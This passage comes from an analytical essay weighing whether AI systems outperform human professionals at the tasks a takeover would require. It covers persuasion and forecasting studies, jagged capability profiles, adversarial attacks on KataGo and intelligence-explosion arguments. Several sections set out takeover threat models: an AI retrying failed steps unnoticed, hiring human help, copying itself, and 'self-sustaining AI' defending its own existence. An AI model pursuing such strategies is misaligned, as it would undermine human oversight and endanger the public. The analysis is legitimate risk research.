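| Best performers in the preliminary tournament | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI system that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. The coaching did not significantly improve their results. The claim that AI beat every group is an intersection claim of the kind described above. It passed each of the five comparisons easily, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

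In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation. Fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and length. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the restriction, the difference between AI and the debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI system therefore seems to win by supplying more material, and there is no sign that its individual sentences are more persuasive.

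The unrestricted result is the relevant one for the risk argument because an AI system could use its speed against people. But after a median of ten months, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, leaving it 1.5 points ahead of the human persuaders. A temporary change of mind is enough to get one payment approved, but a coalition needs longer-lasting support to hold together.

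The human groups also left out experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, who Hackenburg and colleagues note might do better. They note too that their participants were talking to strangers. All the conversations were in text, so these experiments provide no score for face-to-face negotiation if that is a separate task on the list.

### Forecasting

Predicting events is part of strategy, and anyone can check later whether the predictions were right. In spring 2026 Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI forecasters on 99 questions about economics, politics, technology and other subjects. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts. The AI forecasters had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

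The AI team trailed by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. On a yes-or-no question, a 1.25-point deficit means giving about 1% less probability to what happened. A year earlier, the AI team had trailed by 20 points. The professionals did better individually, taking nine of the top ten places in a combined ranking.

The result is compatible with a small lead for either side. Judging by the width of the interval, a test on 99 questions would have only about a 19% chance of detecting a true two-point lead for the AI team. An intersection-union test that included this comparison would have at most the same chance of detecting dominance, however decisive the other tests were. Detecting a two-point lead with 90% probability would take roughly 900 questions.

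ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. On its leaderboard from 20 April 2026, reproduced in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the superforecasters' median forecast scored 70.9 and the best AI system 67.9, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. By July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the difference between the superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant. One system ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events and so depend more on judgement than on looking up data.

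The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions and gives forecasters no credit for working in teams or updating their predictions. The professionals on Metaculus made their forecasts at the same time as the AI systems, and their 99 questions included numerical and multiple-choice ones, so their result is the better guide.

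### Long-range strategy and running a business

Strategy is the hardest task on the list to score. A five-year plan takes five years to judge, and by then the AI model that wrote it is long out of date. One company's success or failure is also only a single result, and it depends heavily on luck.

A tester could have many people and AI systems each run the same simulated company or campaign from the same starting point, against opponents who respond, with the scoring method defined in advance. Enough repetitions would average out luck. The tester would then have to show that people who do well in the simulation also do well in real organisations, or the score would measure only skill at the simulation.

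The results on science, hacking, paid work, persuasion and forecasting cannot replace such a test. The freelance clients said what they wanted, the physicists chose the problems, and Metaculus picked questions that would be settled within about five months. A strategist has to decide which goals are worth pursuing, and then whether to keep pursuing or abandon them over years. AI systems may be much better or much worse than people at this.

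### The profile in December 2026

| Task | Date of evidence | Human comparator | AI result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set problems in theoretical physics | October 2026 | None measured; estimates of experts' time | 49 of 50 | Not shown |
| Particular open problems in mathematics | September 2026 | Everyone who had tried them | Solved | Above, on those problems |
| Choosing research questions | October 2026 | None measured; physicists' impressions | Seems weaker | Not shown |
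| Breaking into a simulated network | December 2026 | None | 12 of 12 | Not shown |
| Finding weaknesses in a real network | December 2025 | Ten professionals | Ahead of nine | Not shown |
| Freelance projects | November 2026 | The professional who did each project | 41.3% at least as good | Below |
| Persuasion by text | 2026 | Elite debaters and professional fundraisers | 4 to 6 points ahead | Above |
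| Persuasion face to face | – | None | – | Not shown |
| Forecasting | Spring 2026 | Ten professionals | 1.25 points behind | Not shown |
| Long-range strategy or running a business | – | None | – | Not shown |

The claim that current AI systems dominate human professionals is false if freelance work belongs on the list of tasks. Otherwise it is undecided, because most of the remaining tasks have no adequate human comparison.

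The "not shown" verdicts don't mean that humans won. In physics and hacking, the AI systems reached or came close to a perfect score, but no group of people has taken the same tests. Testing people would be fairly cheap. Several teams of professional hackers could attempt Zero Energy under the conditions the models had, and specialists could work through one another's physics problems. If they also succeeded nearly every time, the tester would need to use harder tests or compare time and cost.

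The table also combines results from different AI systems. GPT-6 Astra solved the physics problems, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 did the freelance work, and the persuasion experiments used older models such as Claude Opus 4.6. If the best AI score on a task is below the human one, every AI system is below it, so none dominates. But AI scores above the human ones on all ten rows wouldn't show that any single system dominates, unless one system achieved them all or the systems could work together as one.

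The table leaves out two of the six tasks a defender might list: running factories or transport, which none of these tests involved, and AI research, which matters largely because it might raise the other scores. No row compares an AI system with a large organisation that has its own frontier AI tools, although a government or company trying to stop such a system would be that kind of organisation.

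## What a weak spot in an uneven profile does to the danger claim

In late 2026, AI systems are better than elite debaters at changing minds by text but still fall short of professionals on freelance projects. Researchers call a profile jagged if it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. A serious objection to the risk argument is that AI systems work so differently from people that they will always have weaknesses that people lack. On this view, taking and keeping power requires many abilities at once, so the weakest one limits what the others can achieve, and opponents can look for the weakness and attack it. If this is true, a system could be the world's best researcher, hacker and persuader and still fail to take control.

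### Strange intelligence and savant systems

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that the weaknesses will last. It builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a savant system, one that far exceeds people in some areas and falls far below them in others. Schneider counts chatbots such as ChatGPT as savant systems.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A mind is familiar to the extent that it acts like ours and reaches its results by similar means. Octopuses are stranger to us than dogs are, but AI systems are stranger still because, unlike animals, they don't have to find food and mates. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over machines for as long as the two have different architectures, so they think savant systems are much more likely than a superintelligence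 that beats people at virtually every intellectual task.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't infer from AI systems' blind spots that the systems lack intelligence. A program may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Equally, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system has broad abilities. A critic can cite Chilson and Schwitzgebel for the claim that gaps in AI systems' abilities will last, but not for the claim that a system that makes one ridiculous mistake must be harmless.

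Chilson and Schwitzgebel's inference that humans will keep lasting advantages because AI has a different architecture is weak. A calculator works nothing like a brain, yet it beats people at arithmetic. A different design is a good reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but an AI could still exceed humans even at its weakest ability. The advantages that people keep may also have little to do with power. Manual dexterity, one of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples, matters for running power stations but not for hacking or persuasion.

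### How uneven AI systems have been

The best-known experiment on jaggedness used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model available, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic tasks, as reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The results circulated as a working paper in September 2023, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), and appeared in a journal in March 2026.

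About half the consultants developed a new shoe in up to 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and received grades about 32% higher. The other half advised a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They were given a spreadsheet that looked complete, and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The right brand was chosen by 84.5% of the consultants without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompts.

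Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the brand assignment so that GPT-4 would struggle without human guidance, and tested it beforehand to make sure. The experiment therefore can't show how common such failures were, but it does show that they occurred on tasks close to ones GPT-4 did well, and that experienced professionals often missed them. It measured consultants who used GPT-4, so it provides no score for GPT-4 alone.

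*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader profile. It adapts tests from a leading theory of human cognitive abilities and scores a system out of 10 in each of ten domains. A total of 100 means that the system matches a well-educated adult.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
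| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 has a very uneven profile, but it dominates GPT-4, scoring higher in seven domains and tying in three. Neither model could keep learning from its own experience, which Hendrycks and colleagues think may be the biggest obstacle to human-level AI.

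In August 2026 the official page for Hendrycks and colleagues' framework still showed only these two models. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight capabilities for newer models. Google's two Gemini 3 models have the highest overall levels. Across the systems it covers, factual memory, language and social understanding are among the strongest capabilities. Planning actions, working out means to an end, and tracking objects that are out of sight are among the weakest. Weak planning is a more direct problem for a defender of the risk argument than weak vision, because planning is central to strategy. But a system can still be stronger than a person in its weakest capability.

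Evaluators need human scores to tell whether a system falls below people in any area. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing each system with a sample of people on ten mental faculties. It distinguishes a system that beats the median person on all ten from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. Both are dominance claims, but the second sets a much higher human standard. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical.

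### A system can be uneven and still dominate

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure unevenness. For each task, they take the system's lead over the human average and divide it by the standard deviation of the human scores. They cap the result at 3 in either direction so that one extreme score doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these leads across tasks. Their worked example uses a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles:

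| | Lead in mathematics | Lead in visual puzzles | Average lead | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro is still uneven, but even its weaker result is above the human average, so it dominates that average on these two tasks. Morris and colleagues chose the tests only to illustrate the method, but the example shows how quickly a weakness can disappear. On the visual puzzles, where people average 64%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 41% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%.

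Samuelson's inequality shows how large an average lead has to be to make up for unevenness. On n tasks, the lowest lead can be at most J√(n − 1) below the average lead, which is about 2.24J for six tasks. A system with Gemini 3 Pro's J of 0.91 would therefore be above the human average on all six if its average lead exceeded about 2.04 standard deviations. To beat the best person at each task, it would need an average lead several standard deviations larger, which a measure capped at 3 can't register.

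Genewein and colleagues leave open whether jaggedness is a fundamental property of AI or an artefact of comparing AI with people. Morris and colleagues take the second view of the concept, since they call a system smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. The answer matters more to a theory of intelligence than to the risk argument, because the risk argument already compares AI with people.

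In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) offers a mathematical reason to expect jaggedness to survive as systems grow. He places tasks along a line and assumes that a system has the right answers at scattered points. Between these points the system has to estimate, and its expected error is largest in the middle of a long gap. Gans compares the points to the pylons of a bridge. If spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the way on the long, sagging spans. Averaged over the distance they walk, the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres long.

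Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still walks 80% of the way on the longer ones. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

The same arithmetic can also support the risk argument. Suppose a person's bridge has spans of 5 metres throughout. The original AI bridge is better in some places and worse in others, so neither dominates the other. After the doubling, even the AI's longest span is 4 metres, so the AI dominates the person although its profile is as uneven as before.

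This assumes that every ability will improve. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, explain why some might not. Training changes a system in many small steps, each of which mostly improves what the training objective rewards. Abilities that the objective barely rewards, such as long-range planning, gain little. With a fixed training budget, improving one ability leaves less for the others, unless they share a common basis. This is close to Kelly's appeal to engineering trade-offs. But developers can enlarge the budget, and Shu and Wei's model implies that adding an objective aimed at a neglected ability can revive it. Their paper is purely theoretical, and its predictions still need testing.

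### What one low score costs

If a gap remains, its effect depends on how the tasks combine. Suppose an AI system scores 20 on five tasks and 1 on the sixth, while humans score 10 on each. A score is the amount of work done in an hour. The last column shows what happens if the AI can hire humans for the sixth task, raising its score there to 10.

| Way of combining the scores | Humans | AI alone | AI with hired help |
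|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 16.8 | 18.3 |
| Harmonic mean | 10 | 4.8 | 17.1 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Highest score | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The average is the right formula when all the tasks yield something interchangeable, such as money. A system that earns twice as much as people in five trades can earn almost nothing in a sixth and still earn more overall.

The harmonic mean, which Imas and colleagues used for firms, fits a project that needs equal amounts of each kind of work, done one after another. Humans need a tenth of an hour for each of the six parts, or 0.6 hours in total. The AI finishes the first five parts in a quarter of an hour but needs an hour for the sixth. It takes 1.25 hours, about twice as long as the humans, and spends 80% of that time on the one task it does badly. The harmonic mean is the six units of work divided by the total time, or 10 units per hour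 for the humans and 4.8 for the AI.

Improving the five strong skills wouldn't help much. Even if the AI did those parts instantly, it would still need an hour for the sixth, and its harmonic mean could never pass 6. Raising the weak skill from 1 to just under 2.9 would be enough to match the humans' score. So under this formula, the AI can match people overall with one skill at less than a third of human level.

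The lowest score applies when the tasks run at the same time and depend on each other, as on an assembly line, where the slowest station sets the pace. If success at any one task is enough, the highest score applies, as when an attacker needs only one way into a building.

Hendrycks and colleagues favour something close to the lowest score. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile. But the lowest score and the harmonic mean are both zero for GPT-4 and GPT-5, because neither model could store new memories, even though GPT-5 was better in seven domains. A missing ability matters only for work that can't be done without it.

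*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* considers which capabilities each test item demands and combines them with a "soft minimum", a formula that gives weaker capabilities more influence without ignoring the stronger ones. A defender or critic of the risk argument could likewise list the abilities needed for each step of a plan to take power.

### Workarounds and hired help

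Defenders of the risk argument can reply that a system doesn't have to be good at a task if it can get the work done another way. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". A model that can't store memories can reread a very long record of its work, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. They consider both poor substitutes and argue that rereading becomes impractical when a job needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

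But a poor substitute may be enough. In the example, a workaround that raised the sixth score from 1 to 3 would put the AI ahead of people on the harmonic mean. If the lowest score decided the outcome, the workaround would have to raise it to 10 to match people. The reply is therefore strong for projects with separate stages but weak for activities in which everything has to work at once. A system skilled at AI research might also fix its own weakness, depending on how much such research improves other abilities.

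Hiring people to do the sixth task raises the AI's harmonic mean from 4.8 to 17.1, but the system's output falls by 72% if they leave. Hiring also changes the comparison, because the 17.1 is the combined score of the AI and the workers. If those workers are among the opponents, the AI can't count their score as its own.

The system also has to know that it needs help. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that competent adults make up for their weaknesses partly through metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking. For example, a student who procrastinates and gets a D at midterm can try twice as hard afterwards. In the paper's chess endgame example, an AI agent had tools and feedback but seemed to lack metacognition. The paper expects later models to fix particular failures like this one. A system without metacognition may keep doing a job it should have handed over.

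The consultants, who were using GPT-4, had the same trouble. It handled the spreadsheet correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews, and Harvard Business School attributes the consultants' wrong answers to their trust in its analysis. If trained professionals couldn't tell where GPT-4's analysis stopped being reliable, we can't assume that a system could identify its own weak spots. It could test itself quickly and with few resources when the right answers are available, but they rarely are for a new kind of negotiation or a military crisis.

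### Danger without dominance

A second reply is that a system does not need to dominate people to be dangerous. Under Carlsmith's condition, it only has to outperform them at some set of tasks, so a weak sixth skill matters only if every set that would make the system dangerous includes that skill.

Hendrycks and colleagues list several types of AI that could arrive before or after human-level AI. One could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Another could carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids or banks. A third, "self-sustaining AI", could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. People could cause a disaster with either of the first two by supplying whatever skills the system lacked.

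The effect of jaggedness on loss of control is less clear. Morris and colleagues suggest that a highly jagged system may be a specialist that needs people to bridge its gaps, and that it is arguably less likely to escape control than a smoother one. They also warn that a system with great scientific skill but little common sense could pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences.

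They recommend tracking both the peaks and the general floor of ability. They think a rising floor is a warning sign because complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, rarely depend on one narrow skill. But they also think systems with high peaks could transform society long before the floor reaches human level.

The second reply is therefore a better defense of the claim that jagged AI can cause catastrophes than of the claim that it could take power by itself. One extraordinary skill and a human accomplice may be enough to cause a disaster, which is close to the highest-score formula. Keeping control for years also takes electricity, repairs and responses to new opposition, and a failure in any of these could end it. A defender who stops claiming dominance still has to name a sufficient set of abilities and explain why the system's weak spot lies outside it.

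### Weaknesses that a system can't outsource

Some weaknesses, such as unreliability, affect everything a system does, so it can't avoid them by delegating, as it could with a separate task. Suppose a plan has six steps, and all of them must succeed at the first attempt. Humans who succeed at each step 90% of the time complete the plan 53% of the time. An AI that succeeds 99% of the time on five steps and 50% on the sixth completes it 48% of the time. If the AI can attempt the sixth step up to five times without anybody noticing, its chance rises to 92%. Unreliability is therefore a serious bottleneck when the first failure alerts the opponents, but often only a minor problem when failures go unnoticed.

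Hiring people to check its work would help the system only if they could recognise its mistakes. Few people could do that in fields where the system is far ahead of every human. Where people could, checking would slow the system down, and the checkers would learn what it was doing.

An uneven profile also affects trust. *Cognitive Dark Matter* argues that people find it hard to work with AI systems that fail unpredictably, because human intuitions about who can do what no longer apply. A person who explains a contract clearly can usually also notice that two of its pages contradict each other, but in an AI system the first ability is poor evidence of the second.

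But the consultant experiment suggests that unreliable systems can win trust they don't deserve. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the brand recommendations for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. Recommendations written with GPT-4 scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale than those written without it. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 wrote more convincing recommendations. Hidden errors may eventually drive away a system's allies, but a system that needed trust for only a week might get it.

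Learning on the job may be the hardest ability to replace. During a long struggle, opponents change their passwords, tactics and leaders. A system that couldn't store new memories could keep notes, but notes are a poor record of a skill such as reading a particular rival's moods. It could employ a person who had that skill, but it would lose the skill if that person left. This gap would hardly matter in a takeover that lasted only a few hours.

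### When the opponent chooses the task

Tests usually sample typical tasks, but an opponent can choose the ones a system does worst. On Gans's bridge, someone crossing from end to end experiences an average span of 6.8 metres, but an opponent who knows where the pylons are can make every fight happen on the 8-metre spans. The difference is greater if the pylons stand at random, as in Gans's main model. A randomly chosen task then falls in a span that is, on average, twice the mean length, while the longest of a thousand spans would be about 7.5 times the mean.

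Go provides a real case of a weak spot within a single task. By 2023 the Go program KataGo was far stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published that year, described programs trained only to beat KataGo. They won more than 97% of their games against it, even when it ran at a superhuman level.

Human amateurs could beat these attacking programs, even though the programs could beat KataGo and KataGo could beat any amateur. No single number for strength at Go can predict all three results. The attackers' main trick was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

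KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different neural network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. Go has fixed rules and a small board, so removing such weaknesses from a system that acts in the real world is likely to be harder.

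The case also suggests a limit on how finely a critic may split a task. A part of a task deserves its own score if it comes up often or if an opponent can force it to come up. Positions with rings of stones rarely decided ordinary games, so they would have looked like an absurdly narrow category, but they mattered because an opponent could create them.

The attackers had a large advantage because they could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo for as long as they liked. Among the people who might oppose a dangerous AI system, its developer is the most likely to have such a copy. The developer could search for weaknesses in advance and keep some in reserve. But a weakness that would let people stop the system might also let criminals misuse it or make it fail at ordinary work, so the developer has strong reasons to repair it. A system that had copied itself elsewhere might also change in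 ways that removed the weakness.

An AI system can also look for weak spots in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention slow reading, very limited working memory and the inability to do several demanding things at once. People who control the electricity supply can make the outcome depend on physical operations, but a system that can hold ten thousand conversations at the same time can make it depend on speed.

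## Whether skill at AI research raises the other capabilities

An AI system that negotiates badly might be good enough at AI research to build one that negotiates well. The weakness would then last only until the new system was built. I. J. Good's predicted intelligence explosion would go much further, with machines designing ever better machines. Both predictions are about how capabilities grow, and a dominance comparison can't test them because it shows only which of two systems is ahead at the time.

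Suppose any given system gets the same score on every task. In one series of systems the scores are 60, 70, 75 and 77.5, and in a second they are 60, 70, 90 and 130. In both series, each system dominates the one before it, and "each machine can design a better one" is true. If the patterns continue, the first series never reaches 80, while the gains in the second keep doubling.

A defender who predicts an intelligence explosion therefore has to say how much better each system is than the last. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that the defender can do this for a single capability, without measuring intelligence as a whole.

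### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers starts from Good's argument, which depends on the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis.

He then grants that there may be no single thing called intelligence, and replaces it with two specific capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. H is a capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science, create weapons or take over the world. In an argument from dominance, G would be skill at AI research, and H would be each of the other strategically relevant tasks in turn.

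Let G(a) be a positive number that measures how much of G system a has. Let G′(a) be the highest level of G that a could give to a system it created. Chalmers defines three relations:

- G strictly tracks H if, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b), H(a)/H(b) is at least G(a)/G(b). A system with 1.5 times as much G then has at least 1.5 times as much H.
- G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H, every system with enough G exceeds that level. H may rise very slowly, but it can't level off.
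- G is self-amplifying, starting from humans, if people can create a system with more G than they have, and G strictly tracks G′ in the line of ever-better systems that follows.

The argument has two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans.
2. G loosely tracks H in the systems that follow.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, G and H will both rise far above human levels.

A defeater is anything that stops people or AI systems from using their ability to create better systems. It could be a war, a shortage of energy, a law or a lack of interest. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People might decide not to continue, or an AI system might realise that creating a successor was against its own interests.

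The proof starts with humans as system 0 and the first AI system with more G as system 1. Let δ be G(1)/G(0), which is greater than 1. By strict tracking, G′(1) is at least δ times G′(0). Humans created system 1, so G′(0) is at least G(1). System 1 can therefore create a system 2 with at least δ times its own G. The same reasoning applies to every later system, so after n generations G is at least δⁿ times the human level. G therefore eventually exceeds any limit, and by loose tracking so does H.

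If δ is 1.5, G first exceeds 100 times the human level after 12 generations and 1,000 times after 18. The proof doesn't specify how long a generation lasts. Twelve generations could take three years or a century, so Chalmers needs a further premise about fast hardware to conclude that the later steps would be quick.

### When H levels off

The table follows three invented versions of H as G grows by half in each generation. Humans score 10 on each of them.

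| | After 1 generation | After 6 | After 12 | After 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (humans = 1) | 1.5 | 11 | 130 | 1,478 |
| Weapons research, rising slowly without limit | 11.8 | 20.6 | 31.1 | 41.7 |
| Persuasion, levelling off at 20 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| Long-range strategy, levelling off at 8 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

G loosely tracks only weapons research. Persuasion never passes 20, so Chalmers's second premise is false for it, yet every system in that row scores above the humans. A defender can therefore establish dominance with less than loose tracking, since each H only has to pass the human comparator's score and can then stop growing. Strategy fails this test in the example, because even a thousandfold gain in AI research leaves it below the human level.

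Chalmers calls such failures correlation obstacles. He writes that a self-amplifying rise in programming ability might not bring any greater ability to solve social problems, wage war or make peace. This is a formal version of the worry about jagged profiles, since a system with enormous G and mediocre H would be very jagged. He regards the strength of the correlations as an open question, but offers two reasons for optimism about the argument.

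The correlation between G and H has to hold only within some type of system, perhaps a single architecture, as long as systems of that type can keep building others of the same type. G also needs to track only H′, the ability to create systems with H, rather than H itself. Chalmers's example is happiness. Good designers aren't especially likely to be happy, but they are somewhat more likely to be able to design happy systems.

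The second point helps a defender a good deal, because an AI that is skilled at AI research but not at strategy might still build one that is skilled at strategy. But that would be a different system, so the defender also has to claim either that the two would work together or that the first could give the skill to an improved version of itself.

### The scale comes back for one capability

Dominance only requires ranking systems on each task, but strict tracking compares ratios, so it requires a ratio scale for G. Chalmers points out that if the explosion argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure.

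In the example, humans and the first two AI systems have G levels of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. Scoring them 1, 2 and 3 instead keeps them in the same order and amounts to using a logarithmic scale. The first AI system then has twice the human score. But it can build a system that scores 3, and humans can build one that scores 2, so its ability to build is only 1.5 times theirs. Strict tracking therefore fails on the new scale, although the systems themselves haven't changed.

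Chalmers replies that the measure has to fit people's intuitive sense of how much more capable one system is than another. That standard is vague and depends on the kind of agreement Kelly said nobody has. A defender does better to choose a unit with a practical meaning, such as how many days of expert research a system completes in a day. Such a unit is much easier to defend for one capability than for intelligence as a whole, so replacing "intelligence" with G still helps the defender, though G still has to be measured.

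### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Even on an agreed scale, growth may slow down. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on unsupported assumptions about growth. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that AI systems will then improve at an accelerating rate until they are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says this claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence.

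He gives four further reasons for doubt:

- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it produced less than one.
- One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm can run faster and the rest can't, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast.
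- Growth runs into physical limits, such as the heat that a chip can bear and the size of an atom.
- Large increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in performance. Across chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reserves, exponential growth in computing bought only linear improvement.

Chalmers's argument fails if the gains shrink quickly enough from one generation to the next. If G rises by 50% in the first generation, 25% in the second, 12.5% in the third and so on, it never reaches 2.4 times its starting level. Chalmers considers a similar series (10%, 5%, 2.5%) and calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of their kind. He answers that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in the things designed. His example is Alan Turing, who wasn't very different from an average person but designed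 a computer, when the average person designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that high returns last. He adds that Chalmers switches between intelligence and the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. And if the example is about design ability alone, the gap between Turing and an average person was not small. These objections succeed. In a reply to commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers wrote that his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it. He also repeated a parody he had heard from a teacher in Berkeley, in which a "superteacher" could train even better teachers,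 who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects that, presumably because being 10% better at teaching doesn't make one's pupils 10% better teachers.

However, Thorstad's own evidence is less decisive than it looks. From 1971 to 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, but chips kept improving at the same pace because companies put in far more labour and capital. AI that does research also adds labour, so its effect on progress depends on whether labour grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

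If each doubling of capability multiplies the research labour that AI supplies by four, and each doubling needs three times as much labour as the one before, then each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. If the first takes a year, seven doublings, or a 128-fold rise, take about three and a half years. If the labour needed instead rises fivefold each time, each doubling takes a quarter longer than the last, and the same rise takes about 15 years. Only the first case is an explosion, although ideas become harder to find in both.

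The evidence from chess has the same problem as Chalmers's G, which is that it depends on the choice of scale. On the usual rating system, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so when ratings rise steadily, the odds of winning grow exponentially. Thorstad can fairly ask defenders which scale they mean, but he can't assume that the rating scale is the true one either.

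Thorstad also allows that falling research productivity may not be a severe threat to progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Passing the best humans at a list of tasks may require no more progress than that. In the slower example above, capability still rises 128-fold in 15 years. A defender could accept Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion and still expect dominance, though people would have much longer to prepare.

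### How fast AI research is speeding up

The most direct evidence about G comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a small team's eleven weeks of access to internal data at Anthropic. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

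METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number:

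| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

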